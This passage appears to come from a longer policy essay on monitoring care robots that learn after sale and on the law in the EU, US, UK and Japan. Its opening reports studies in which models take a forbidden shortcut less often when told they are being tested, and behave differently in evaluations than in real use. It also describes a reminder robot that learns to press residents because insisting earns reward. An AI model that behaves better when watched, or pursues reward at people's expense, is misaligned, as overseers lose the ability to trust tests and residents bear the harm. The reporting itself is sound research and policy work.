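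The text in which a model plans its actions can reveal such a suspicion, but reading it may become a less reliable check. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

One small experiment suggests that a model can behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line at the start stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the result very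 tentative because the research took only a couple of days.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

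The two results may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at its purpose. In any case, a hospital cannot assume that a robot always behaves better in a staged test than in real use. A model that mistakes an emergency drill for a test of obedience might follow a bad order that it would refuse on a real ward.

The best check is to compare the robot's behaviour in staged tests with its logged behaviour in similar situations on ordinary days. If it calls a nurse in 98 per cent of staged falls but in only 80 per cent of real ones, the care home should use the real figure to decide how much authority the robot keeps. Serious falls are too rare for a quick comparison, so the home can start with common events, such as a resident refusing a reminder. The home can also mix test situations into the normal day, provided that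 they put nobody at risk and residents or their representatives have agreed to them in advance.

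## What the law already requires

The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have no separate statute for care robots that learn. They apply their laws on medical devices, machines, consumer goods and AI, and which of these apply depends largely on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. A nursing home that measures distress and reviews its robot on fixed dates may therefore be doing far more than the law requires or slightly less, depending on the robot.

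### How the stated purpose sets the category

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease or compensating for a disability. Authorities infer the intention from the label, the instructions, the advertising and the clinical evaluation, so a firm cannot advertise a product as a treatment and then avoid the regulation with a disclaimer in the small print.

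Suppose the reminder robot's manufacturer sells it as a companion that encourages residents to stay active. Another firm makes a powered leg exoskeleton that learns how hard to push at each step.

| What the manufacturer says it is for | Category in the EU | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Companion that encourages residents to stay active | Machine, and a consumer product if private buyers are likely to use it | The manufacturer |
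| Exoskeleton that helps stroke patients relearn to walk | Medical device, normally class IIa or IIb | A notified body |
| The same exoskeleton, for healthy people who tire on long walks | Machine, and probably a consumer product | The manufacturer, unless learning software performs a safety function |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Medical device classes run from I, the lowest risk, to III, the highest.

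The two exoskeletons may have the same motors and software, but there is some reason to treat them differently, because a stroke patient with little feeling in one leg may not notice a wrong push until she falls. The rule suits fixed products better than ones that learn, however. If the companion robot learned to ask about pain because such questions keep residents talking, it would be collecting information about symptoms every day while its label still described it only as a companion.

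### What the AI Act already requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes effect in stages, the last in August 2028. Its ban on exploiting vulnerable people, which has applied since 2 February 2025, is the rule that comes closest to covering the reminder robot's habit of insisting. The ban applies to AI that exploits a weakness due to age or disability and materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

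The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a manufacturer cannot excuse harmful behaviour the robot has learned by showing that nobody intended it. An unpleasant morning is probably not significant harm, but a man with dementia who has become too afraid to leave his room would have a much stronger case. The Act's preamble also allows lawful medical practice, including physical rehabilitation to which the patient has consented.

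Since 2 August 2026, manufacturers have also had to design AI that talks to people to make clear that it is a machine, unless this is obvious. Most people can see that a wheeled robot is a machine, but some residents of a dementia unit may not. A care home that uses emotion-recognition software must tell the people exposed to it. The Act bans using AI to infer emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, so a robot that infers residents' emotions from their faces should not do the same with nurses.

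The home also has to train its staff, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. Deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, so a nurse could attend an afternoon course and still not know that the robot learns.

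### High-risk systems and the postponed duties

The AI Act's rules on logging, human oversight and monitoring apply only to high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed these rules. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The rules for these systems start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent check before sale. The rules for this second group start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

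The omnibus attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards and of national authorities to apply the rules. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), notes that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

The medical exoskeleton will be classified as high-risk from August 2028, because it must be assessed by a notified body and its learning software could injure someone if it failed. The companion robot will probably not be classified as high-risk on these grounds, because under the omnibus, software used only for user assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

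The companion may still become high-risk through Annex III, which includes emotion recognition. If its manufacturer adds software that infers distress from residents' faces or voices, the high-risk duties will probably apply from December 2027. This category does not cover a robot that detects no emotions, even if a nurse records residents' distress by hand. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the duties by leaving out the sensor that would detect distress.

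A care home that adds such software itself may take over the manufacturer's role. The European Union's omnibus then requires the original manufacturer to give the home documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. The original manufacturer can avoid this duty by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Logging, oversight and learning under the AI Act

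A high-risk system must be able to record automatically, throughout its life, events that help people identify risks and substantial changes and monitor the system in use. For most systems, including care robots, the Act does not specify which data to record, so it does not expressly require a record of the reward, the policy or the probability of each action. A manufacturer could argue that a record of movements and error messages is enough. An authority could reply that nobody can identify a learned change without knowing the policy.

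Manufacturers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for the daughter who complained in November about a morning in mid-May, because the home could lawfully have deleted the log entry by the end of November.

The manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must appoint overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is close to the definition of a responsible person. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of deployers' duties, lists competent human oversight, monitoring, and informing manufacturers and authorities of risks and incidents. The Act does not specify how many robots one overseer may watch, or how much time that person must have.

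Deployers have to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the manufacturer has much influence over what they look for. If the instructions cover only the battery and the success rate, a care home could comply while the robot upsets more and more residents. The home must act if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but it may not find a reason if it never measures distress.

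Article 15 is one of two provisions that deal specifically with learning after sale. It requires manufacturers to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement fits the robot that gives quiet residents fewer chances to talk, but it fits the insistent robot less well because that robot learned correctly from the wrong reward.

Article 43 normally requires a new assessment for a substantial change to an approved system, but not for a change that the manufacturer described in advance and that formed part of the first assessment. For a high-risk version of the reminder robot, the manufacturer could state that the share of insistent reminders may vary between zero and 20 per cent. A rise to 95 per cent would then fall outside the description. If the manufacturer wrote "between zero and 100 per cent" and the assessor accepted it, the same rise would need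 no new assessment.

Manufacturers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform over their whole lifetime. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the plan for this monitoring, with a template that the omnibus describes as voluntary. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, and sooner in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For medical devices, these breaches are the only incidents that manufacturers must report under the AI Act, because device law already covers injuries.

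Some deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system, and update the assessment when circumstances change. Of all the duties in the Act, this is the closest to ethical monitoring. Apart from some financial uses, it applies only to public bodies and private providers of public services, and only when they use Annex III systems. A publicly funded home whose companion robot recognises emotions would probably have to do the assessment, while a hospital with the medical exoskeleton would not.

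Many robots will be exempt from all these duties for years. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit before the duties begin, the European Union's omnibus allows it to keep selling the same model without meeting them, provided the design does not change significantly. An exoskeleton launched in June 2028 could therefore still be on sale in 2032 without the logs the AI Act requires. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

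The omnibus leaves unclear whether learning can change a robot's design. Replacing the language model probably could change it. A shift in the policy from 50 to 95 per cent insistence probably would not, because the manufacturer designed the robot to adjust that number.

### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The companion robot is a machine, so in December 2026 the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaces the directive on 20 January 2027 and refers directly to machines with "self-evolving behaviour".

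The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment any hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is intended to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If learning software performs a safety function, a notified body must check it. A robot that learned when to brake for a resident with a walking frame would need this check, but one that learned how to phrase a reminder would not.

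The record-keeping rules also cover only safety. Software that performs a safety function must allow data about its safety decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept available for a year. A log of the safety software's versions must be kept available for five years. Authorities may request these records to check whether the machine complies, but the rules give an injured resident no right to see them. The robot need not record its choice between a gentle and an insistent reminder, because that is not a safety decision under these rules.

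The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider psychological stress from interacting with machines when they design them. That could cover a robot that waits too close to someone's chair. But the requirement appears in a provision mainly about moving parts, and it does not require anyone to count how many residents are upset six months later.

The omnibus moved machinery to another section of the AI Act's annexes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical obligations therefore do not apply to such machines. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, including rules on logging, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

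The list of rules that the Commission must carry over omits the deployer's duties. If the learning software in the walker's exoskeleton performs a safety function, the manufacturer will eventually have to monitor the software. But a care home that lends the exoskeleton to residents will have no duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent overseer, whereas a hospital using the medical version will.

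Consumer law fills part of the gap for companion robots bought for private use. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires manufacturers to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they assess its safety. Manufacturers must also investigate complaints and report serious accidents, but buyers have no duty to monitor the robot.

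### Medical devices and their unfinished reform

Of the examples here, the medical exoskeleton is already covered by the most complete monitoring duties. Its manufacturer must gather and analyse data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's lifetime. The manufacturer must also update a safety report at least every two years for a class IIa device, and at least every year for a class IIb or III device. It must report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if somebody dies or suffers an unexpected serious decline in health.

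Manufacturers must also tell the authority when minor incidents or expected side effects become significantly more frequent or more severe, if this could alter the balance of benefit and risk. This is the legal duty closest to the cumulative sum test. If the exoskeleton gradually learned to push harder and more patients developed sore knees, the manufacturer might have to report the trend even though no single sore knee was serious. The trend would be hard to find if the hospital did not pass on patients' complaints.

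The Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance within the firm, though small firms can use somebody from outside. This person must have the necessary qualifications and ensure that the firm monitors its devices and reports incidents. The firm may not penalise them for doing the job properly.

The posts that deployers must fill come mostly from national law. Germany, for example, requires health facilities that regularly employ more than 20 people, including care homes that use medical devices professionally, to appoint a medical device safety officer. The officer handles incident reports and recalls. Data protection law also requires many care homes and hospitals to have a data protection officer, who can examine what a robot records but has no mandate to judge whether it pesters people.

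The omnibus left medical devices fully under the AI Act, but a separate reform may remove them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move them to the same section of the AI Act's annexes as machinery. A hospital would then lose its AI Act duty to oversee the exoskeleton, unless the new device rules restored that duty. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the proposal would also replace the general five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews by notified bodies.

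The proposal is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of it, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The national governments agreed their own position on 8 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). Their position would also end routine recertification for most devices and simplify the rules for devices that use AI. Negotiations can start once Parliament adopts its position, so a hospital should plan for the existing duties and expect them to change.

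### Who pays for what a robot learned

The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

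For injuries, this answers much of Matthias's argument about learning machines. In his example, a robot dog gallops into a child. The child's parents would not have to show that anybody programmed it to gallop. They would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is plausible.

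The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, which usually excludes distress. A resident who develops an anxiety disorder could claim, but one who is upset for ten minutes every morning could not. Claimants normally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the liable party, so a manufacturer that deletes its logs after six months may lack the evidence to defend itself.

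The directive does not cover the nursing home's own mistakes, such as ignoring an alarm. Claims over such mistakes fall under national negligence and contract law. The Commission proposed common rules to help people sue over harm from AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The United States and planned changes

In the United States, the manufacturer's intended use also decides whether a robot is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the exoskeleton for stroke patients, but generally leaves alone low-risk products marketed only for general wellness. A companion robot that encourages exercise can fall into this group. Consumer safety law still applies to it if private customers buy it, and its manufacturer must report certain dangerous defects.

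Since the end of 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal authority to approve changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device. According to the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. It can include changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another.

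Suppose the exoskeleton's manufacturer plans to use data from new clinics every six months to retrain the software that detects the start of a step. The plan permits a new version if it detects at least 97 per cent of steps in a fixed test and never exceeds the approved force. A version that meets both conditions could go to hospitals without a new application, but one that detects only 96 per cent of steps could not. A version for children would also fall outside the plan, however well it performed, because the FDA authorised the device for adults.

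Such a plan would suit the reminder robot well if the robot were a medical device. The manufacturer would have to state the acceptable range of insistence and how it will test for distress. But the FDA would review the plan mainly for safety and effectiveness, so it could authorize the plan without considering whether residents want a robot to press them.

The rules for monitoring devices in use are less developed. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that encouraged manufacturers of AI devices to plan how they will monitor performance. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of such devices in real use, including how to detect drift. Neither document created a legal duty. The agency can order surveillance studies for some higher-risk devices, but it does not require them for every device that learns.

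Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred, within 30 days. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Unlike many of the European rules, the requirement for hospitals and nursing homes puts a duty directly on the deployer, but only after someone has died or been seriously injured.

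### The United Kingdom and the clinical safety officer

Great Britain strengthened its medical device rules on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must now run a surveillance system for each device, look for trends and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, normally within 15 days. Northern Ireland largely follows EU device law. The UK government expects the EU's proposed reform to bring the two systems closer together, according to its *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*.

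England also has a role well suited to monitoring robots, the clinical safety officer. One NHS standard requires manufacturers of health IT to have such an officer, and another requires the same of organisations that deploy it. The officer must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each organisation keeps a hazard log and a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. It must reconsider both when the system changes.

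For the exoskeleton in an NHS hospital, the officer might list "pushes before the patient is ready" as a hazard and require a therapist to be present. If the manufacturer then installs a new model, the officer has to check whether the safety case is still valid. The standards count psychological trauma as harm, so the officer could also list the distress that a reminder robot causes.

But the standards cover health IT, and it may be unclear whether that includes a companion robot in a private care home. They also focus on clinical risk, which leaves out a loss of dignity that harms nobody's health. And local learning, unlike a software update, has no obvious point at which the officer would reconsider the safety case.

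### Japan's committees in care homes

Japan treats medical robots much as Europe and the United States do. Since 2020, its device law has allowed manufacturers to get approval for a plan of later changes. The law covers the exoskeleton for stroke patients, but not companion robots or most lifting aids without a medical purpose.

Japan's long-term care insurance instead places duties on the care home. Since April 2024, the rules have called for residential homes to set up a committee that considers residents' safety, the quality of care and the staff's workload. Existing homes have until the end of March 2027 to comply. Homes can also receive an extra payment for using approved kinds of technology, such as sensors that monitor residents in bed. In return, they have to keep improving how they work and submit data every year, including on residents' satisfaction or wellbeing.

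This may be the most promising model for the reminder robot, because the duty applies whether or not the robot is a medical device. A committee that includes nurses could ask whether residents like being pressed to exercise. But the scheme aims largely to save labour, and a home may be reluctant to report that its new technology upsets people. The scheme does not require the committee to read a robot's log or to notice that its policy has changed. A reminder robot alone would probably not qualify for the payment.

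### Safety standards

The best-known safety standard for care robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not medical devices. It addresses hazards including collisions, mental stress and wrong autonomous decisions. Its revision widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general. A separate standard, IEC 80601-2-78, covers medical rehabilitation robots.

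Manufacturers are legally required to follow a standard only if a law says so. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a standard on quality management for medical devices, so American manufacturers must follow it. In the EU, following a standard is usually optional. The European Parliament explains that authorities presume a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements if it conforms to a standard officially published for that purpose. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard must show compliance in another way.

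IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, is voluntary, but a hospital could require it in a purchase contract. The hospital would then at least have a claim if the robot arrived without the promised log.

### Who must monitor what

| Law | Who must monitor | What | How often | Who is told | Ethical effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Manufacturer | Performance and compliance | Throughout the system's life | Authority, after a serious incident | Breaches of fundamental rights |
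| The same Act and dates | Deployer | Operation, following the instructions | During use, no fixed interval | Manufacturer and authority, if there is a risk | Rights assessment for some deployers |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Quality, performance and safety | Continuously; report every one or two years from class IIa upwards | Authority and notified body | Only as harm to health |
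| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Manufacturer | Complaints and faults; safety decisions must be recordable | As the risk requires | Authority, if there is a risk or on request | Psychological stress, in the design |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturer | Complaints and accidents | As they occur | Authority, and buyers if there is a danger | Only as a risk to health |
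| US device law | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | As they occur | FDA | No |
| US device law | Hospital or nursing home | Deaths and serious injuries | As they occur | Manufacturer, and FDA after a death | No |
| British device law | Manufacturer | Safety, performance and trends | Continuously | Device regulator | Only as harm to health |
| NHS standards in England | Deployer, through its clinical safety officer | Clinical hazards of health IT | During use and after changes | The organisation's management | Psychological harm |
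| Japanese care insurance | Care home committee | Safety, quality of care and workload | Regularly; yearly data for extra payment | Health ministry, if the home claims the payment | Partly, as residents' wellbeing |

The largest gap concerns the companion robot that is neither a medical device nor high-risk. In the EU, its manufacturer must deal with complaints and accidents, but neither the manufacturer nor the care home has a specific duty to find out what the robot has learned. If its reminders cause distress 19.2 per cent of the time, the robot upsets residents about 2,100 times a year. Probably none of those episodes would count as a serious incident.

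General care law partly addresses this. English rules require care providers to treat people with dignity and respect, and US federal rules give nursing home residents a right to self-determination. An inspector could object to the insistent robot under either rule. But she would have to see the behaviour herself or receive a complaint, because neither rule requires the home to examine what a machine has learned to do.

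The deployer's duties are weak even where the manufacturer's are strong. The manufacturer must do most of the monitoring described in the table, but it does not see the residents. The care home often has to act only after a serious injury or as the instructions require. The clinical safety officer and the Japanese committee are exceptions, but neither is expressly required to look for learned behaviour.

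A robot's behavior can also change faster than its safety reports are updated. The reminder robot learns to insist within a week, while the safety report for a class IIa device may be two years old. Continuous monitoring could detect the change between reports, but only if the manufacturer had chosen to track the share of insistent reminders.

Finally, none of the laws in the table clearly requires anyone to tell a resident or her family that her robot's behavior has changed since she agreed to it. She may have agreed in May to a robot that was gentle half the time, and by November have one that almost always insists.

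## Should monitoring be a legal duty?

In the EU, no law specifically requires anyone to find out what a companion robot has learned in a nursing home. The argument for such a duty runs as follows:

1. A learning robot can start to harm people after its approval.
2. Many patients and residents cannot notice the harm or report it.
3. Tests before sale cannot rule it out.
4. Monitoring during use would catch enough of it to be worthwhile.
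5. Manufacturers and care providers will not monitor enough unless they have to.
6. Technical monitoring misses harm to dignity, privacy and self-determination.
7. The law should require a precaution that protects people who cannot protect themselves, provided that the cost is reasonable and nothing simpler works as well.

Therefore, the law should require both technical and ethical monitoring.

The first five premises are empirical, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The sixth depends partly on what counts as a technical check. The seventh is a moral judgement, although it also raises empirical questions about costs and alternatives.

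### Harm that appears after approval

Robots can change in unwanted ways after people start using them. The talking robot in the Japanese shopping mall changed its style of speech according to the reward, and while Kiwi was learning, it gave some autistic children games that were too hard. But there seem to be no published cases in which a patient's injury or serious distress was traced to something a care robot learned. Few care homes have robots that learn, and fewer still keep logs that could reveal such a case, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence about whether such harm occurs.

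The European Parliament was willing to act on the premise in 2017, when its legal affairs committee argued in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* that learning robots would interact with their surroundings in "a unique and unforeseeable manner". This goes too far, because the reminder robot's insistence was easy to predict. The committee was also mainly concerned with compensation after an accident, which is a different problem from noticing a change in a robot's behaviour before one happens.

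In 2005, UNESCO's advisory commission COMEST defined the precautionary principle as, roughly, the idea that people should act to avoid or reduce morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain. Such harm includes threats to health and harm imposed without adequate regard for the human rights of those affected. In its 2017 report on robots, COMEST recommended introducing new ones in small, well-monitored settings. According to Gènéthique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics*, COMEST's ethical framework can apply at every level from engineers' codes of conduct to national laws and international conventions. The framework therefore does not settle whether monitoring should be a legal duty.

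The reminder robot fits COMEST's definition fairly well, because distress is plausible and the residents never agreed to it. But precaution can also count against restrictions, because if a home bans the robot, some residents will exercise less and may fall more often. Monitoring largely avoids this problem because the robot keeps working, and the home can monitor less if no problems are found. The precautionary argument therefore gives good support to a reversible measure that imposes little burden, but much weaker support to a burdensome one.

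### Residents who cannot complain

The Alzheimer's Society estimates that about 70 per cent of people in British care homes have dementia or severe memory problems. Many of them could not report that a robot had become pushier. Tamir points out that people with dementia gradually lose the capacity to make decisions, so carers have to reassess it over time. A resident who agrees to a gentle robot may no longer be able to judge it by the time it has become insistent. Tamir adds that even people with no cognitive impairment may struggle to give informed consent to a technology so new to them.

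This premise is well supported for dementia units but not for health care as a whole. A patient recovering from a hip operation can complain to her physiotherapist the same morning, so a legal duty could reasonably require less on her ward than in a dementia unit.

### What tests before sale can settle

In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018), Winfield and Jirotka explain why learning undermines approval. Engineers usually verify a system on the assumption that its behaviour will never change, so the verification probably no longer holds once the system learns. They consider the problem difficult but perhaps solvable.

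The manufacturer could test the reminder robot's two extremes, but testing is much harder for a robot that composes its own sentences. The manufacturer also cannot test even a simple robot on residents who have not moved in yet. This is the best-supported premise, if it is limited to robots with many possible behaviours or changing users.

Certification is still useful. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), Winfield called for standards to certify the safety of robots, including care robots, and welcomed the Parliament committee's idea of a European robotics agency.

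### Would monitoring catch enough?

The statistical test described earlier can detect a sudden rise in insistent reminders within a morning, but only because somebody decided to count them. It would miss a robot that learned to visit shy residents less often. No published trial seems to have compared homes that monitor learning robots with homes that do not, so there is no direct evidence for this premise.

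Supporters of a legal duty often point to aviation. Winfield and Jirotka attribute the safety of airliners to tough certification and public accident investigations as well as good design. Their explanation is plausible, but they give no figures that separate the effect of the rules from the effect of better aircraft.

English hospitals are a more useful comparison. Since April 2001, they have had to report every bloodstream infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. They counted about 7,300 cases in the first year and 7,700 in the third, so counting alone did not bring the number down. In late 2004, the government told hospitals to halve the infections by 2008, and it later backed the target with a hygiene code and inspections. In the year to March 2009, hospitals counted about 2,900 cases, 62 per cent fewer than at the peak.

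A related bacterium, MSSA, also causes bloodstream infections, but more antibiotics work against it. Hospitals have had to report MSSA bloodstream infections since 2011, but there has been no comparable national target for them. The count rose from about 8,800 in the first full year to about 12,000 seven years later.

The fall in MRSA was not due to the target alone. Hospitals also ran hand-washing campaigns and screened patients on admission, and the most common strains may have been declining anyway. But the figures are evidence that a duty to measure harm achieves little unless somebody also has to reduce it. A law that only required nursing homes to log residents' distress might produce good records without reducing the distress.

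Copying the MRSA target would be risky, however. A laboratory test can show whether the bacterium is in a blood sample, but a nurse has to judge whether a resident looked upset. A home ordered to halve distress could meet the target by recording less of it. Like the reminder robot, staff could improve a number without improving what it measures. An outside observer should therefore watch a sample of reminders and compare the results with the home's records.

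### Would anybody do it unasked?

A 1986 study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that American hospitals reported fewer than 1 per cent of medical device problems to the FDA when reporting was voluntary. The evidence on AI is more recent but less direct. For example, Stanford HAI noted weak monitoring, and UCSF reported missing robustness tests.

Publishing ethical principles does not seem to be enough. Winfield and Jirotka counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI by the end of 2017, seven of them from that year, but found little evidence that anyone was putting them into practice. They want organisations to publish a code of conduct, protect staff who raise concerns, train everyone in ethics, assess the ethical risks of new products and be open about how they do all this. They also want senior managers to sincerely value these practices, though they admit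 this is hard to prove. They say that standards sometimes need "teeth", meaning regulation that makes compliance compulsory, but they do not specifically propose a legal duty to monitor every learning robot in use.

Voluntary standards can work well when customers notice a failure. Winfield and Jirotka observe that no law forces manufacturers to follow the technical standard for Wi-Fi, but a firm that ignored it would soon lose its customers. A care home can tell on the first day that a robot won't connect to the network, but it may never find out that the robot upsets two more residents a day than before. If it doesn't, it has no reason to choose another manufacturer.

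Some people in the industry want binding rules too. In 2019, researchers from two European projects on inclusive and wearable robots called for a European regulation of assistive robots, mainly to give manufacturers legal certainty and set a minimum for safety. In workshops they had held at a robotics conference, 59 per cent of those voting on the question wanted public regulation to make robots inclusive, about a fifth were unsure and another fifth were sceptical. Each workshop had only 30 to 40 people, most of them connected with robotics, and nobody asked them about monitoring learned behaviour. The vote shows some support for regulation among people who build or study robots, but it doesn't show how carefully firms would monitor without it.

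### Harm that technical checks miss

If technical monitoring means comparing a robot with its specification, it will miss any harm that the specification leaves out. The reminder robot works as specified but still upsets people. A manufacturer could add a limit on distress to the specification, and a technical check would then catch the problem. The boundary between technical and ethical monitoring therefore depends on which harms people have thought to measure.

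Some questions still need a person who knows the resident. Tamir thinks no existing framework fits humanlike care robots, and proposes an "ethics of techno-care" for them. The ethics of care, for example, assumes a carer who feels for the other person, while robot ethics tends to use "autonomy" to mean the machine's independence. One of the seven elements of Tamir's framework, "minimally-necessary deception", allows a robot to seem human only as far as the person's wellbeing requires. A technician cannot tell from a log whether a robot's affectionate tone exceeds that limit. Somebody has to find out whether the tone comforts the resident and whether she thinks a real person is speaking.

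Ethical monitoring also needs technical help. Tamir suggests that a robot helping a resident undress could turn its head away to preserve her dignity. The gesture might reassure both her and an ethics reviewer even if a second camera in the robot's chest kept recording, which only a technical check would reveal.

Tamir would hold developers and deployers accountable for harm, but proposes ethical guidance rather than a specific legal duty to monitor. Tamir also describes the framework as theoretical and wants randomised trials before such robots move from the laboratory into practice. The framework is therefore good support for the claim that technical checks are incomplete, but weaker support for the claim that a law would fill the gap.

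### The case that existing law is enough

Rajamäki and Helin, in *Ethics and Accountability of Care Robots*, reach almost the opposite conclusion, that the ethical problems raised in earlier academic work were "not relevant" to care robots in practice. For SHAPES, a European health care project, they interviewed five people in Finland between January and March 2022: a lawyer, a practical nurse, the head of a robotics firm, an older person's relative and a technology consultant.

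They argue that a care provider is already responsible for the quality of its services, whether people or robots deliver them, and that a human always remains accountable. They add that patients already have the right to refuse treatment, and that robots should only make simple yes-or-no decisions, so that any mistake comes from misreading the situation. On this view, the real ethical questions are about thresholds and training data. A robot that calls for help only when an emergency is almost certain will miss some emergencies, but one that calls too readily will raise so many false alarms that it becomes useless.

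The argument from patients' rights is stronger than many supporters of new laws admit. The nurse said that even persuading a patient can be legally questionable in Finland. If so, the insistent robot may already be breaking the rules there, and a new law against pestering residents would add nothing. But nobody can enforce the existing rule without knowing what the robot does, so the law still needs a duty to monitor it.

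The point about simple decisions does not hold for the reminder robot. It chooses between only two actions and can correctly recognize that a resident has said no, but it still learns to insist because insisting earns more reward. Rajamäki and Helin also suggest that complex autonomous care robots might never exist. Language models have since made this much less convincing, although most care robots are still simple.

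Their emphasis on thresholds supports monitoring, because a home can find out whether its robot's emergency threshold is right only by recording missed emergencies and false alarms. Rajamäki and Helin propose a public dataset on which authorities could test each firm's software without seeing its code. These tests would help with approval, but they could not show what a robot later learned from 30 particular residents.

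Five interviews are also too few to show that a class of problems is irrelevant, especially as none of the interviewees was a resident. But the study does give lawmakers a good reason not to duplicate existing duties. For example, a hospital in England that already has a clinical safety officer should be able to add monitoring of learned behaviour to that person's work without creating another post.

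### Costs, paperwork and disagreement

A duty to monitor would take more time per resident in small homes than in large ones. Suppose training, meetings and fixed reviews take 100 hours a year, regardless of how many robots a home has. Alarms and routine reviews add about 15 hours per robot, based on the workload estimated for the home with ten robots. A home with one robot and 30 residents would then spend about 115 hours a year, or nearly four hours per resident. The home with ten robots and 300 residents would spend about 250 hours, or less than one hour per resident.

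Monitoring may still be worthwhile for the small home. The insistent robot upsets residents about 2,100 times a year, compared with about 440 times if it gives only gentle reminders. If monitoring leads the home to restore gentle reminders, it takes about four minutes of staff time for each distressing episode prevented. But a poor home might take those minutes from somebody who needs help with lunch, so the state should pay for the work or let homes share it. Small manufacturers have a similar problem paying to archive models and build recorders. A shared open-source recorder would be a better way to help them than an exemption, because a small firm's robot can upset residents just as much as a large firm's.

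A legal duty to monitor could become mere paperwork, and no wording of the law will remove that risk. A home can complete a questionnaire every six months without anyone watching the robot give a reminder. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by requiring a few results instead of long descriptions, for example how often residents became distressed, what the home changed and whether distress then fell. They can also keep the list short, because a nurse who has to record 40 items about each reminder will probably copy yesterday's answers.

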